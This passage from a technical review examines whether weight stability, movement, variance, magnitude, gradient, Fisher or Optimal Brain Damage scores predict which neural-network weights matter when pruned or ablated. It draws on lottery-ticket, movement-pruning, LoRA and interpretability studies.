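score = Σ(step²) × end / (learning rate × (end − start))

The sum runs over the weight's steps during training, and "start" and "end" are the weight's first and last values. Under plain gradient descent, a step is minus the learning rate times the gradient, so step²/(learning rate) is roughly how much that step lowered the loss. The sum therefore estimates how much the weight's own moves lowered the loss. The remaining factor, end/(end − start), scales that estimate from the distance between the weight's first and last values to its final distance from zero. For example, if a weight goes from 0.1 to 0.5 in two steps of 0.2 at a learning rate of 0.1, the sum is 0.8 and the factor is 1.25, so the score is 1.0. For a weight that never moves, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so it can't rank the weights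 whose importance is in question here.

### Keeping the weights that moved most

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) made a better-controlled comparison using the lottery ticket procedure, which Frankle and Carbin had introduced shortly before. In this procedure, researchers train a network, prune some of its weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and train again, usually for many rounds. The mask records which weights are kept, and the mask criterion is the rule for choosing them.

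Zhou and colleagues tried nine criteria on four small networks. One network classified handwritten digits (the MNIST benchmark) and three classified small photos (CIFAR-10). Six criteria kept either the largest or the smallest weights, measured at the start of training, at the end, or at both. Two were based on movement and kept either the weights with the largest net displacement or those whose magnitude had grown most. The ninth kept random weights as a control.

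Keeping the weights that had grown most worked as well as keeping the largest final weights, and slightly better in two of the networks trained on photos. Keeping the weights that had moved farthest from their starting values also produced pruned networks that could perform as well as the original or better. None of the nine criteria kept the weights that had moved least, so the study did not directly test whether stability is a good reason to keep a weight.

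One of the nine kept weights that were small both before and after training. Such weights can't have moved far, so it kept many still weights as a side effect. The resulting networks did worse than randomly pruned ones, but this result does not show whether the weights were poor choices because they were still or because they were small.

### Large weights are mostly weights that moved

In a network trained from scratch, final magnitude and net displacement are hard to separate. Training usually starts from small random values, so a weight can become large only by moving. Here are four invented weights:

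| Weight | Start | End | Final magnitude | Net displacement | Growth in magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| K | −0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| L | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| M | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

All three criteria rank these weights in the order J, K, L, M. If deleting J and K does the most damage, the cause may be their size, their movement or both. Even if damage depended only on final magnitude, the most stable weights would look unimportant because they are small.

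If the starting weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and training adds an independent normal change with a standard deviation of 0.10, the correlation between net displacement and final magnitude is 0.77. In such a network, keeping the most-moved weights largely repeats magnitude pruning.

Comparing weights of similar final magnitude would separate the effect of movement from that of magnitude, but a network like this one has almost no large weights that hardly moved. A weight that ended at 0.45 after moving only 0.05 would have to start at 0.40 or more, which is at least eight standard deviations from zero.

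The criterion based on growth in magnitude comes closest to this comparison. It subtracts starting magnitude from final magnitude, so if two weights end equally large, it gives a higher score to the one that started smaller, which has usually moved further. The criterion's slight advantage in two networks is therefore weak evidence against preferring stable weights once magnitude is known. The evidence is weak partly because the lottery ticket procedure retrains the remaining weights from their starting values, so it measures which weights are useful for training a smaller network. A weight can be useful for that even if the original trained network didn't depend on it.

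A weight can also move because other weights were removed. Fladmark and colleagues compared the trained values of the remaining weights before and after pruning. The more weights they pruned, the more these values changed, and they changed most after random pruning. They suggest that random pruning removes some important weights and the remaining ones have to compensate. If so, how far a weight moves depends partly on which other weights are still in the network.

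### Why masks favour weights that keep their sign

Zhou and colleagues took masks from trained networks and applied them to the same networks' untrained starting values, with no further training. An untrained digit network gets about 10% of answers right by chance. A mask that kept the largest final weights raised this to nearly 40%, and one that kept weights that were both large at the end and had the same sign as at the start raised it to 80%. On CIFAR-10, where chance is also 10%, the second criterion gave 24%.

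This result can be explained more simply, without assuming that weights with persistent signs are the important ones. The masked network uses starting values, so a mask can only keep a starting value or replace it with zero. Suppose two weights both start at 0.05, and training takes one to 0.60 and the other to −0.60. At 0.05, the first weight pushes the output slightly in the right direction, but the second pushes it slightly in the wrong direction, so replacing the second with zero brings it closer to its trained value. The second weight may be just as important in the trained network, even though its starting value is no use without training.

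The same reasoning explains why masks based on final magnitude work at all without training. Weights that shrank are more likely to end up small, so the mask tends to set them to zero, which moves them further in the direction training was taking them. Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation by setting a pruned weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and otherwise freezing it at its starting value. This worked about as well as the standard procedure when they pruned few weights, and better when they pruned many. Doing the reverse worked worse than freezing every pruned weight at its starting value.

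After Zhou and colleagues trained the masked networks, those with the same-sign mask lost their advantage and did slightly worse than networks that kept the largest final weights regardless of sign. Zhou and colleagues suggest that too few weights may have met the same-sign rule, so the remaining places in the mask were filled at random.

### Movement pruning and the direction of movement

Fine-tuning largely removes the correlation between displacement and final magnitude, because a pretrained model's weights already vary widely in size and fine-tuning moves them only slightly. If we keep the starting spread of 0.05 from the earlier calculation but reduce the spread of the changes from 0.10 to 0.005, the correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.01.

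Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020), in *Movement Pruning*, used this setting to compare movement with magnitude. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, and pruned it at the same time. Because fine-tuning hardly changed the weights, magnitude pruning deleted nearly the same ones whatever the task. Their alternative gives each weight the score

−Σ(gradient × weight)

summed over the steps of fine-tuning. A negative gradient pushes a weight up. If the weight is positive, this takes it away from zero and raises its score. If the weight is negative, the same push takes it towards zero and lowers its score. The method keeps the weights with the highest scores.

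Under plain gradient descent, minus the gradient is the step divided by the learning rate. A little algebra then gives the score for a weight that stays in the network throughout:

learning rate × score = ½(end² − start²) − ½Σ(step²)

The last term is small if the weight moves steadily in small steps. Leaving it out gives these scores for four possible moves:

| Start | End | Net displacement | Learning rate × score |
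| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.045 |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The first three weights have the same net displacement, but their scores are positive, negative and zero because movement pruning, despite its name, measures growth away from zero. A weight that never moves scores zero, which ranks it below the weights that grew and above those that shrank. The score also depends on the weight's size, because the formula multiplies by the weight. A move from 0.50 to 0.51 scores about 34 times as high as a move from 0.01 to 0.02.

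Sanh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for taking the direction of a weight's movement into account. They prove that if the loss is smooth and the learning rate is small, the training loss doesn't rise when one weight overtakes another in the ranking and replaces it. The guarantee fails if weights are ranked by the absolute value of the score, because the method would then also keep weights that training was pushing strongly towards zero.

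Which method worked best depended on how many weights were kept. With more than 70% of the weights left, magnitude pruning was the best method, and movement pruning lost accuracy quickly. With less than 15% left, movement pruning was clearly better. On a question-answering test, full BERT scored 88.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answers. With 3% of the weights left, magnitude pruning scored 54.5 and movement pruning 76.3. A "soft" version of movement pruning, which keeps every weight whose score is above a fixed threshold rather than keeping a fixed share of each matrix, reached 79.9.

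Movement pruning ranks weights that barely move in the middle, which may explain why it did badly when it deleted few weights. Many large pretrained weights barely move during fine-tuning, so they score near zero and rank below small weights that grew a little. Movement pruning can therefore delete a large weight that is important for BERT's general language ability, just because training on the new task didn't make it grow.

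Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Pre-trained Language Models Without Fine-Tuning*, then removed movement altogether. They froze all of BERT's weights and trained only the scores that decide which ones to keep. Each score is the frozen weight multiplied by minus the sum of its gradients, so it shows whether training would have pushed the weight away from zero if it had been free to move. These are the F1 scores on the same question-answering test:

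| Weights left | Magnitude | Movement | Soft movement | Frozen weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 78.5 | 81.7 | 81.5 | 84.3 |
| 3% | 54.5 | 76.3 | 79.9 | 81.0 |

The frozen method also beat magnitude pruning when most of the weights remained, which movement pruning had failed to do. Jiang and colleagues also changed the training objective and the output layer, so freezing may not account for the whole improvement. Even so, every weight in their model ended training where it started, and the gradients contained enough information to choose which ones to keep. A weight that stays still may be under strong pressure to grow, strong pressure to shrink or no pressure.

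### Weights that can be frozen safely

Some studies selected weights by how little they moved. Sammani, Elsayed and Hamdi (2020), in *How Important Are Network Weights?*, froze weights with small gradients from the third epoch of training. Freezing 80% of the weights in VGG19, an image classifier, lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.24%. Freezing 70% of another classifier, DenseNet-121, lowered accuracy by 0.57%, and freezing half of ResNet-110 lowered it by 0.9%. In a photo-captioning network, freezing 60% of the weights improved the score.

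Sammani and colleagues interpret a small gradient as a sign that a weight already has a good value. That may be true of many weights, but harmless freezing shows only that a weight needs no further change. Freezing preserves whatever the weight contributes, so it could be harmless either because the weight had already reached an essential value or because it leads into a dead unit. To tell these cases apart, we would have to delete the frozen weights.

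Many weights may be safe to freeze. Zhang and colleagues, whose layer-reset experiments are described in the first section, cite work in which networks reached comparable performance with only a small fraction of their weights trained. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights is therefore a useful control for any freezing study.

Riedel and Segev (2024), in *Neural Network Structure Simplification by Assessing Evolution in Node Weight Magnitude*, measured the stability of whole units (nodes) by counting the epochs in which the magnitude of a node's weights stayed within a set tolerance. On four datasets, they found that networks approached stability in different ways, and that convolutional networks tended to add influential nodes early in training. They report that the method's main advantage is speed, because it can avoid the repeated training that many simplification methods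 require. However, nodes whose weights stay near zero also get a high count, so the measure has to be combined with weight magnitude.

In *Neural Network Optimization with Weight Evolution*, Belhaouari and Islam averaged each weight's values over training, giving later values more influence, and pruned the weights with the least important averages. On several image classifiers, they report more compression with less loss of accuracy than pruning by final magnitude. If the average uses signed values, a weight that keeps switching between 0.5 and −0.5 scores near zero, while one that stays at 0.5 scores 0.5. Their result would then support keeping weights that are both large and steady. But the improvement could also come from averaging out noise in the final value, which would give a better estimate of magnitude without making stability itself important.

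### Resetting and redrawing layers

Resetting a layer undoes its training, so it tests the importance of the changes rather than of the weights themselves. Zhang and colleagues instead compared networks with frozen residual blocks to networks without those blocks, which tests weights that did not move at all.

Unmoved weights can contribute a lot on a hard task and almost nothing on an easier one, even in the same architecture. In the 101-layer network on ImageNet, the error rate was 36.0% with the untrained blocks frozen and 41.5% with them removed. In the network of the same depth on CIFAR-10, removing the blocks raised the error rate only from 9.21% to 9.23%.

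Resets also show a weakness of net displacement, which misses movement that is later reversed. In some of Zhang and colleagues' 50-layer networks, resetting a layer to its values from the end of the first epoch did more harm than resetting it to its starting values. On CIFAR-10, the layers were further from their starting values after one epoch than at the end of training. On ImageNet, the link between distance and harm was not clear.

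In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same layers are always dispensable. They collected 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers trained on the same images with different methods. They replaced one layer at a time with new random values and measured how much the output probabilities changed, from about 0% (no change) to 100% (a completely different answer).

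No layer was dispensable in every network. Replacing one middle layer changed the outputs by 36% on average, but by 95% in a network trained with PixMix, a method that alters the training images. The first layer and the final classification layer were critical in every network. Training on images designed to fool the network made its layers more critical on average, and several methods that learn without labels left many later layers nearly dispensable. A layer's importance therefore depends on how its network was trained, and the layers that matter in one network may not be the ones that matter in another with the same design.

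These tests replaced a layer with new random values, so they did not isolate the effect of the changes made during training. A network can still work when a layer is returned to its own starting values but fail when that layer gets different random ones, as happened in Zhang and colleagues' digit network. The results also varied between random draws, with a standard error of up to 45% for a few layers, so Gavrikov and colleagues averaged three trials.

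### Tests of variance

The remaining tests measure how much a weight fluctuates rather than how far it moves. They use the signal-to-noise ratio |μ|/σ, where μ is a weight's mean and σ is its standard deviation. Blundell and colleagues, whose pruning method the previous section described, reported that this ratio was related to test performance.

Nalisnick, Anandkumar and Smyth (2015), in *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks*, argued that this ratio penalises high variance when it should reward it. They analysed dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, and concluded that it leaves weights that are either near zero or still work when rescaled. On this view, a large standard deviation is a sign of robustness, because the network performs well over a wide range of that weight's values. They therefore proposed keeping the weights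 with the highest |μ| + σ.

The two rules can rank the same weights in opposite orders. A weight with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.005 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, and a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25 has a ratio of 2, so the signal-to-noise rule deletes the larger weight first. The rival rule gives them scores of 0.025 and 0.75, so it deletes the smaller weight first.

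Nalisnick and colleagues compared the rules on handwritten digits, film reviews and a task that predicts a song's year of release. After ordinary training, they continued with a method that adds random noise to every update, and recorded 10,000 sets of weights as the network moved around its solution. Their σ is therefore close to late variance, except that every weight received extra noise of the same strength. They then deleted weights without retraining. In all three tasks, their rule could remove at least 20% more of the weights before the error rose sharply.

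This is the clearest result against deleting weights because they fluctuate. But Nalisnick and colleagues did not test magnitude alone, which would also delete the smaller weight first in the example above. Adding σ may have improved the ranking, or their rule may have done better only because it didn't divide by σ.

Chen and Garner (2024), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation*, did test the parts separately. They fine-tuned a language model, DeBERTaV3-base, using a method related to LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weight matrices frozen and learns a small correction to each one, built from a fixed number of simple components called its rank. The adaptive version starts with about 50% more components than it needs and removes the least important ones during training. Chen and Garner swapped in different importance scores and averaged the results over the eight language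 tasks of a benchmark called GLUE:

| Score used to choose components | GLUE average, rank 2 | GLUE average, rank 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 89.23 | 89.01 |
| Magnitude | 89.18 | 89.06 |
| Smoothed gradient saliency | 88.97 | 89.00 |
| 1/σ (low variance alone) | 88.95 | 88.86 |
| None (ordinary LoRA, fixed rank) | 88.54 | 88.59 |

Low variance alone was the worst importance score at both ranks, though it still beat ordinary LoRA. Chen and Garner take this as evidence that variance correlates with importance but magnitude is the main indicator. The gaps were tiny, with only 0.28 points between the best and worst scores at rank 2. The signal-to-noise ratio beat magnitude by 0.05 points at rank 2 and trailed it by 0.05 at rank 4, so dividing by σ made no consistent difference.

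The 0.41-point advantage over ordinary LoRA at rank 2 is also hard to attribute to σ, because the two methods used different optimizers and only one adapted the rank. When the adaptive method used ordinary LoRA's optimizer and gradient saliency as its score, it still gained 0.44 points, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from adapting the rank by any reasonable score. Removing components at random would have shown how much. Using low variance as the score spread the surviving components evenly across the model, whereas the other scores concentrated them in particular places.

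The optimizer in this experiment calculated σ from an estimate of curvature, with high curvature giving a low σ, and did not measure how much each weight moved. Ranking weights by 1/σ therefore tested curvature. It would match a ranking by stability only if weights fluctuate less in high-curvature directions, which is uncertain (see the previous section).

In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues repeated the lottery ticket procedure on networks that learn a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. They trained three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and pruned 20% of the remaining weights in each of 20 rounds, until about 1.2% of the original weights were left. They compared three criteria for pruning: the signal-to-noise ratio, the magnitude of the mean, and √(μ² + σ²), which favors weights with high variance much as Nalisnick and colleagues' rule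 does.

In VGG11, the three scores gave practically the same accuracy at every level of pruning. In ResNet-18, the score that rewards variance gave lower accuracy only after more than 98% of the weights were removed. The difference was large only in a small vision transformer (a network with the same basic design as a language model), where accuracy declined steeply and continuously with that score but held up with the other two until more than 90% of the weights were removed. Kuhn and colleagues advise pruning by magnitude first and standard deviation second, and say the mean alone can work well.

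Favoring high-variance weights helped in Nalisnick and colleagues' 2015 tests but hurt or made no difference in Kuhn and colleagues' 2026 tests. Retraining may partly explain the difference. When weights interact, a weight's signal-to-noise ratio estimates how much deleting it would harm the network after the other weights have adjusted. Kuhn and colleagues retrained after every round, so the other weights could adjust, while Nalisnick and colleagues tested the network without retraining it.

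## How well do magnitude, gradient and Fisher scores predict what ablation finds?

In many of the tests so far, magnitude alone did about as well as scores that included movement or variance. Recording stability is worthwhile only if it adds to the scores researchers can compute from a finished network, so we need to know how accurate those scores are. Most of them approximate the rise in loss from deleting a single weight.

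### What each score assumes

A Taylor expansion estimates how much a function changes over a short distance from its slope and curvature at the starting point. Deleting a weight w moves it by −w. If the loss has gradient g and curvature h at the weight's current value, deletion changes the loss by about

−gw + ½hw²

The estimate is exact if the loss is a parabola in that weight. Otherwise, it tends to get worse the further the weight has to move, so large weights are the hardest to score.

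Pruning by magnitude amounts to assuming that g is zero and that h is the same for every weight. The weights then differ only in w², which ranks them in the same order as magnitude.

Gradient saliency ignores curvature and scores each weight w by the absolute value of gw, where g is the gradient of the loss. At a minimum of the loss, the average gradient is zero, so every weight has a saliency of zero, however important it is. Taking the absolute value for each example before averaging avoids this. If a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of 3 on one example and −3 on another, the average gradient gives a saliency of zero, but the average of the absolute values of gw is 1.5. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) used this version in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* and showed that near a minimum it measures how widely gw varies between examples.

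Optimal Brain Damage (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1990) assumes that training has reached a minimum, so it drops the gradient term and scores each weight w by ½hw², where h is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. It also assumes that the other weights stay fixed. At a true minimum, h cannot be negative, so the score should not be negative either. *Magnificent Minified Models* (2023) found that about a third of the estimates were negative.

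The Fisher score replaces h with the Fisher information F, giving ½Fw². *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) derives this score by dropping the first-order term and substituting squared gradients for the Hessian. The score needs only gradients and can't be negative, but F equals the curvature only if the model's probabilities match the data. For the weight with gradients of 3 and −3, F is 9 and the score is 1.125.

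Some studies rank weights by F alone, as *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) does for one of its scores. Without the factor w², the score estimates the harm from changing a weight by a small, fixed amount, so a weight already near zero can rank highest.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and Stork published in the early 1990s, drops the assumption that other weights stay fixed. Its score is w²/(2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ), where H is the full Hessian, including the terms that couple different weights, and [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of H. The score therefore estimates how much removing the weight raises the loss after the other weights have adjusted, which the squared signal-to-noise ratio also tracks when gradient noise is constant and the learning rate is small. The full Hessian of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so nobody can compute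 this score exactly for a large model.

In language models, a few inputs to each layer are much larger than the rest, so a small weight on a large input can affect the output more than a large weight on a small input. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) gives this as the reason magnitude reflects a weight's contribution poorly in these models. Wanda, a widely used pruning method, scores each weight by multiplying its magnitude by the size of its input over a sample of text.

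Deleting a weight changes its unit's output by w times the input, so the square of the Wanda score is exactly the total squared change in that output. Wanda therefore applies Optimal Brain Damage to a substitute loss, the squared change in one layer's output. SparseGPT applies the idea of Optimal Brain Surgeon to the same substitute loss. It uses second-order information and adjusts the remaining weights to restore the layer's output, while Wanda leaves them unchanged, as *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) explains. Neither method measures how much the rest of the model depends on that output, so their scores can't rank weights in different layers against each other. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to remove this limitation by estimating the change in the whole model's loss.

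### Three weights that the scores rank differently

Here are three invented weights that feed the same unit. The loss is a parabola in each one, with the others fixed.

| | R | S | T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average gradient | 0.01 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Curvature | 0.02 | 1 | 4 |
| Typical input size | 0.14 | 1 | 2 |

| Score | R | S | T | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
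| Magnitude | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | R, S, T |
| Gradient saliency (average gradient) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 | T, R, S |
| Curvature alone | 0.02 | 1 | 4 | T, S, R |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.02 | S, T, R |
| Wanda | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.20 | S, T, R |
| Actual rise in loss | 0 | 0.125 | 0.07 | S, T, R |

R is the largest weight, but deleting it doesn't change the loss, because the loss is very flat around R and R is slightly to one side of the minimum. S is the most important weight, but its saliency is zero because it is exactly at its best value. Optimal Brain Damage ranks the weights correctly here, although its score leaves out most of the harm from deleting T, which is still changing. If T's gradient were −2 instead of −0.5, deleting T would raise the loss by 0.22, which is more than deleting S would, but Optimal Brain Damage would still rank S first.

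Scores can disagree just as much in real models. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) compared Wanda scores with gradient size for 2 million LoRA weights in the language model Qwen2.5-3B. The Spearman correlation was 0.086, so the two rankings were almost unrelated. Stable weights could therefore easily appear important by one score and unimportant by another.

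### Filters and features

Most comparisons with real ablation have used groups of weights, because there are far fewer groups than weights to test. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues deleted each of the 4,224 feature maps (the outputs of single filters) in VGG-16, an image classifier they had fine-tuned to recognize birds. They compared the absolute change in loss with several scores. Within layers, the average Spearman correlation was 0.27 for magnitude, 0.59 for Optimal Brain Damage and 0.73 for gradient saliency. But in AlexNet, another classifier, trained on ImageNet, the three correlations were nearly equal, at 0.57, 0.58 and 0.58.

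Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, repeated the test with a squared form of gradient saliency on three networks trained on ImageNet. These are the correlations across all layers:

| Network | Magnitude | Gradient saliency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| VGG11 | 0.81 | 0.999 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

Much of magnitude's weakness as a predictor in DenseNet-201 came from comparing filters in different layers. Within layers, its average correlation with the ablation results was 0.74. A weight of 0.1 may be large in one layer and ordinary in another, so a single ranking of the whole network mixes differences between layers with differences between weights.

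Gradient saliency also predicts ablation results poorly when its scores are scaled differently across layers. In the 2016 AlexNet test, its correlation with ablation fell to 0.11 across all layers, while magnitude's was 0.67. Rescaling the scores within each layer raised saliency's correlation to 0.55 and lowered magnitude's to 0.44.

The sign of a score can also mislead. In the 2016 study, deleting some feature maps lowered the loss, but pruning those maps first gave worse accuracy than pruning the maps whose deletion changed the loss least in either direction. In the 2019 study, Optimal Brain Damage had a correlation of 0.90 with real importance in ResNet-18 when Molchanov and colleagues squared its estimates, but it pruned badly when they used the signed values. Large effects evidently combine to make the network unstable, even when each one looks beneficial on its own.

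Scores can also become outdated as pruning proceeds. The 2019 study found that scores computed once before pruning did much worse than scores recomputed after every round. The top and bottom of the ranking may be more stable, since *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* reports that the most and least important weights tended to keep their places after pruning.

Fisher estimates have been very accurate for interpretable features in language models. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 deletions of features from the middle of Pythia-410M. The Fisher prediction had a correlation of 0.997 with the measured change in the output probabilities, compared with 0.896 for the size of the feature's activation. This is strong evidence that the quadratic approximation can work in a language model. But the calculation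 started from the exact change that each deletion made to the model's internal state, so it only had to predict how that change affected the output. A score for a single weight also has to predict how removing the weight changes the internal state.

### Single weights

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested magnitude on individual weights, despite the word "neurons" in the title. They deleted weights one at a time from image classifiers and ranked them by the resulting loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, slightly more than 25% of the weights in the top tenth by accuracy loss were also in the top tenth by magnitude. Unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so magnitude was informative but missed roughly three quarters of the weights whose deletion reduced accuracy most.

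That ranking is noisy. Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test set had 6,000 images, so accuracy could change only in steps of a sixtieth of a percentage point. Deleting one weight from a network with millions often changes none of its predictions, which leaves many weights tied. Random ordering among ties would pull the overlap towards 10% even if magnitude were a good score. They acknowledge that the ranking is most reliable in LeNet-5, their smallest network.

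Their overlap figures for the smaller weights are also hard to interpret, because their published formula would make the overlaps average 100% across the ten intervals, but the reported overlaps are all about 25% or lower.

Comparing output probabilities avoids most of these ties, because probabilities change even when the top answer doesn't. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) takes this approach with language models whose weights are mostly zero. It runs the model on the same text with and without a given weight and compares the predictions at every position. This shows where in the text the weight matters, as well as how much it matters on average.

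Chen and colleagues also changed a tenth of the weights in ResNet-18 at once. Adding the same small amount to each of the largest tenth reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random tenth and 1 for the smallest. Multiplying the largest tenth by a constant reduced accuracy even more, but that comparison is less fair because multiplication changes large weights by more than small ones.

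The first result suggests that large weights are also more sensitive to nudging. Chen and colleagues ranked the whole network together, so the largest tenth may be concentrated in a few layers, which could also explain the result. Shifting most of a layer's weights in the same direction could do far more harm than shifting the same number of weights scattered across the network.

In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues deleted weights by magnitude and retrained the others for 20 epochs. The networks did not recover from losing the largest tenth. When they split that tenth into narrower bands, the lasting damage in the two ResNets came mainly from a band around the top 0.1%, and the networks recovered almost fully from losing the other bands. They caution that deleting the largest weights removes much of the network's capacity, and they report no measure of variation between runs.

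Combining magnitude with the gradient can identify fragile weights in language models that neither measure finds alone. In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) scored each weight by −gw, where w is the weight's value and g is its gradient, and set weights with the highest or lowest scores to zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, zeroing about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought performance close to zero on most of their coding, mathematics and commonsense tests. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by w or g alone did much less harm.

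However, the score did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. To first order, −gw is the change in loss from deleting a weight, so deleting the weights with the most negative scores should have lowered the loss. Instead, removing weights from either extreme made the models collapse. Saliency seems to identify weights to which the model is sensitive, even where the first-order formula no longer describes the effect of deleting them.

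### Spare capacity and regularization

Deleting one part at a time misses redundancy, as in the first section's example of two weights that could each switch on the same unit. Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for redundancy by averaging a part's contribution over every possible order of adding the parts to the network. In the example, the weight added first switches the unit on, and each weight comes before the other in half the orders, so each gets half the credit.

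*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) estimated Shapley values for the hidden neurons in small networks that classify handwritten digits. It compared each neuron's value with the average magnitude of its incoming and outgoing weights, over ten training runs for each network design. Without regularization (a penalty on large weights), the correlation was close to zero in networks with up to about 50 neurons, roughly the number the task needed, and rose in larger ones. With regularization, the correlation was high at every size, especially under L1, a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.

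Dixit and colleagues suggest that when a network has no neurons to spare, all of them contribute, so size is a poor guide to which matter most. In a larger network, a few neurons can take over the computation and grow, while a regularization penalty shrinks the rest. They found this concentration in networks with 200 neurons, where removing the 40 that contributed most cut the regularized networks' accuracy to chance but left the unregularized one at 50%.

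Developers train most language models with weight decay, so magnitude may be more informative in them than in unregularized networks. Dixit and colleagues tested this only on whole neurons in small networks. A single weight with a small magnitude can still matter if its input is large, which is the assumption behind Wanda.

### Virtual weights in a one-layer transformer

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) make the most detailed comparison of magnitude, a Fisher score and real ablation. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, but scored virtual weights rather than the parameters themselves. A virtual weight describes the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another.

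The parts of this model communicate through the residual stream, a list of 256 numbers at each position in the text. One matrix writes the current token into the stream, and another uses the stream to compute a score for each possible next token. Multiplying the two matrices gives one virtual weight for every pair of input and output tokens. Turner and colleagues computed virtual weights for the model's other connections in the same way. Because single neurons are often hard to interpret, they replaced the neurons in the feed-forward layer with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the layer. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 for every original parameter.

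With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and only 256 numbers in the stream, the model can't set all these connections independently. A single entry in a token's embedding, for example, affects that token's direct connections to all 4,096 outputs. Some connections are therefore side effects of others. Turner and colleagues call these side effects interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

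They measured two things. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss from deleting a virtual weight, so it is negative for a weight that does harm. Effectiveness is a Fisher estimate of how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a direct connection to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

Here s is how active the source is, and p is the probability the model gives the output token. The score has the same form as ½hw², with the average in place of the curvature h. A large weight gets a low score if its source is rarely active or if the output token is almost impossible whenever the source is active. If s is 1, a weight of 3 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 scores 0.08, almost 180 times as much.

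Turner and colleagues found a real case like this in how the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so that weight can only make the predictions worse. Because other connections counteract it, its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts "T" first and "E" second.

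Magnitude worked well for other units. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest virtual weights, all helpful, favour Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Magnitude was misleading for a feature that responds to line breaks. Its largest positive weights came from the token's position in the text, but a second path through attention almost cancelled them, leaving a roughly constant input. Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude.

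Effectiveness separated helpful weights from harmful ones better, but only at the top of the ranking. In a sample of 1,111 virtual weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and those at the very top were all helpful. In each of the six families of connections, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful one.

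The middle of the ranking still mixes helpful and harmful weights because effectiveness depends on the square of a weight's effect, which is positive in both cases. Any score of the form ½Fw² has the same limit. Finding the sign requires measuring the loss. Each virtual weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so Turner and colleagues averaged the effect of each weight in their sample over a billion tokens.

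Turner and colleagues also deleted virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Deleting by magnitude did more harm at every level. However, in a larger sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, most of them very slightly. They estimate that keeping 99% of the total helpfulness would take 13.6% of the virtual weights, about 45 million, or fifteen times the number of parameters in the original model.

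The result shows that most direct connections between these units hardly matter, but not that 70% of the model's own parameters are dispensable. Each virtual weight is a product of matrices, and no edit to the original model is equivalent to deleting one.

Comparing networks trained from different random seeds may also help distinguish useful weights from interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained two such networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful virtual weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated version, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no magnitude threshold could separate them.

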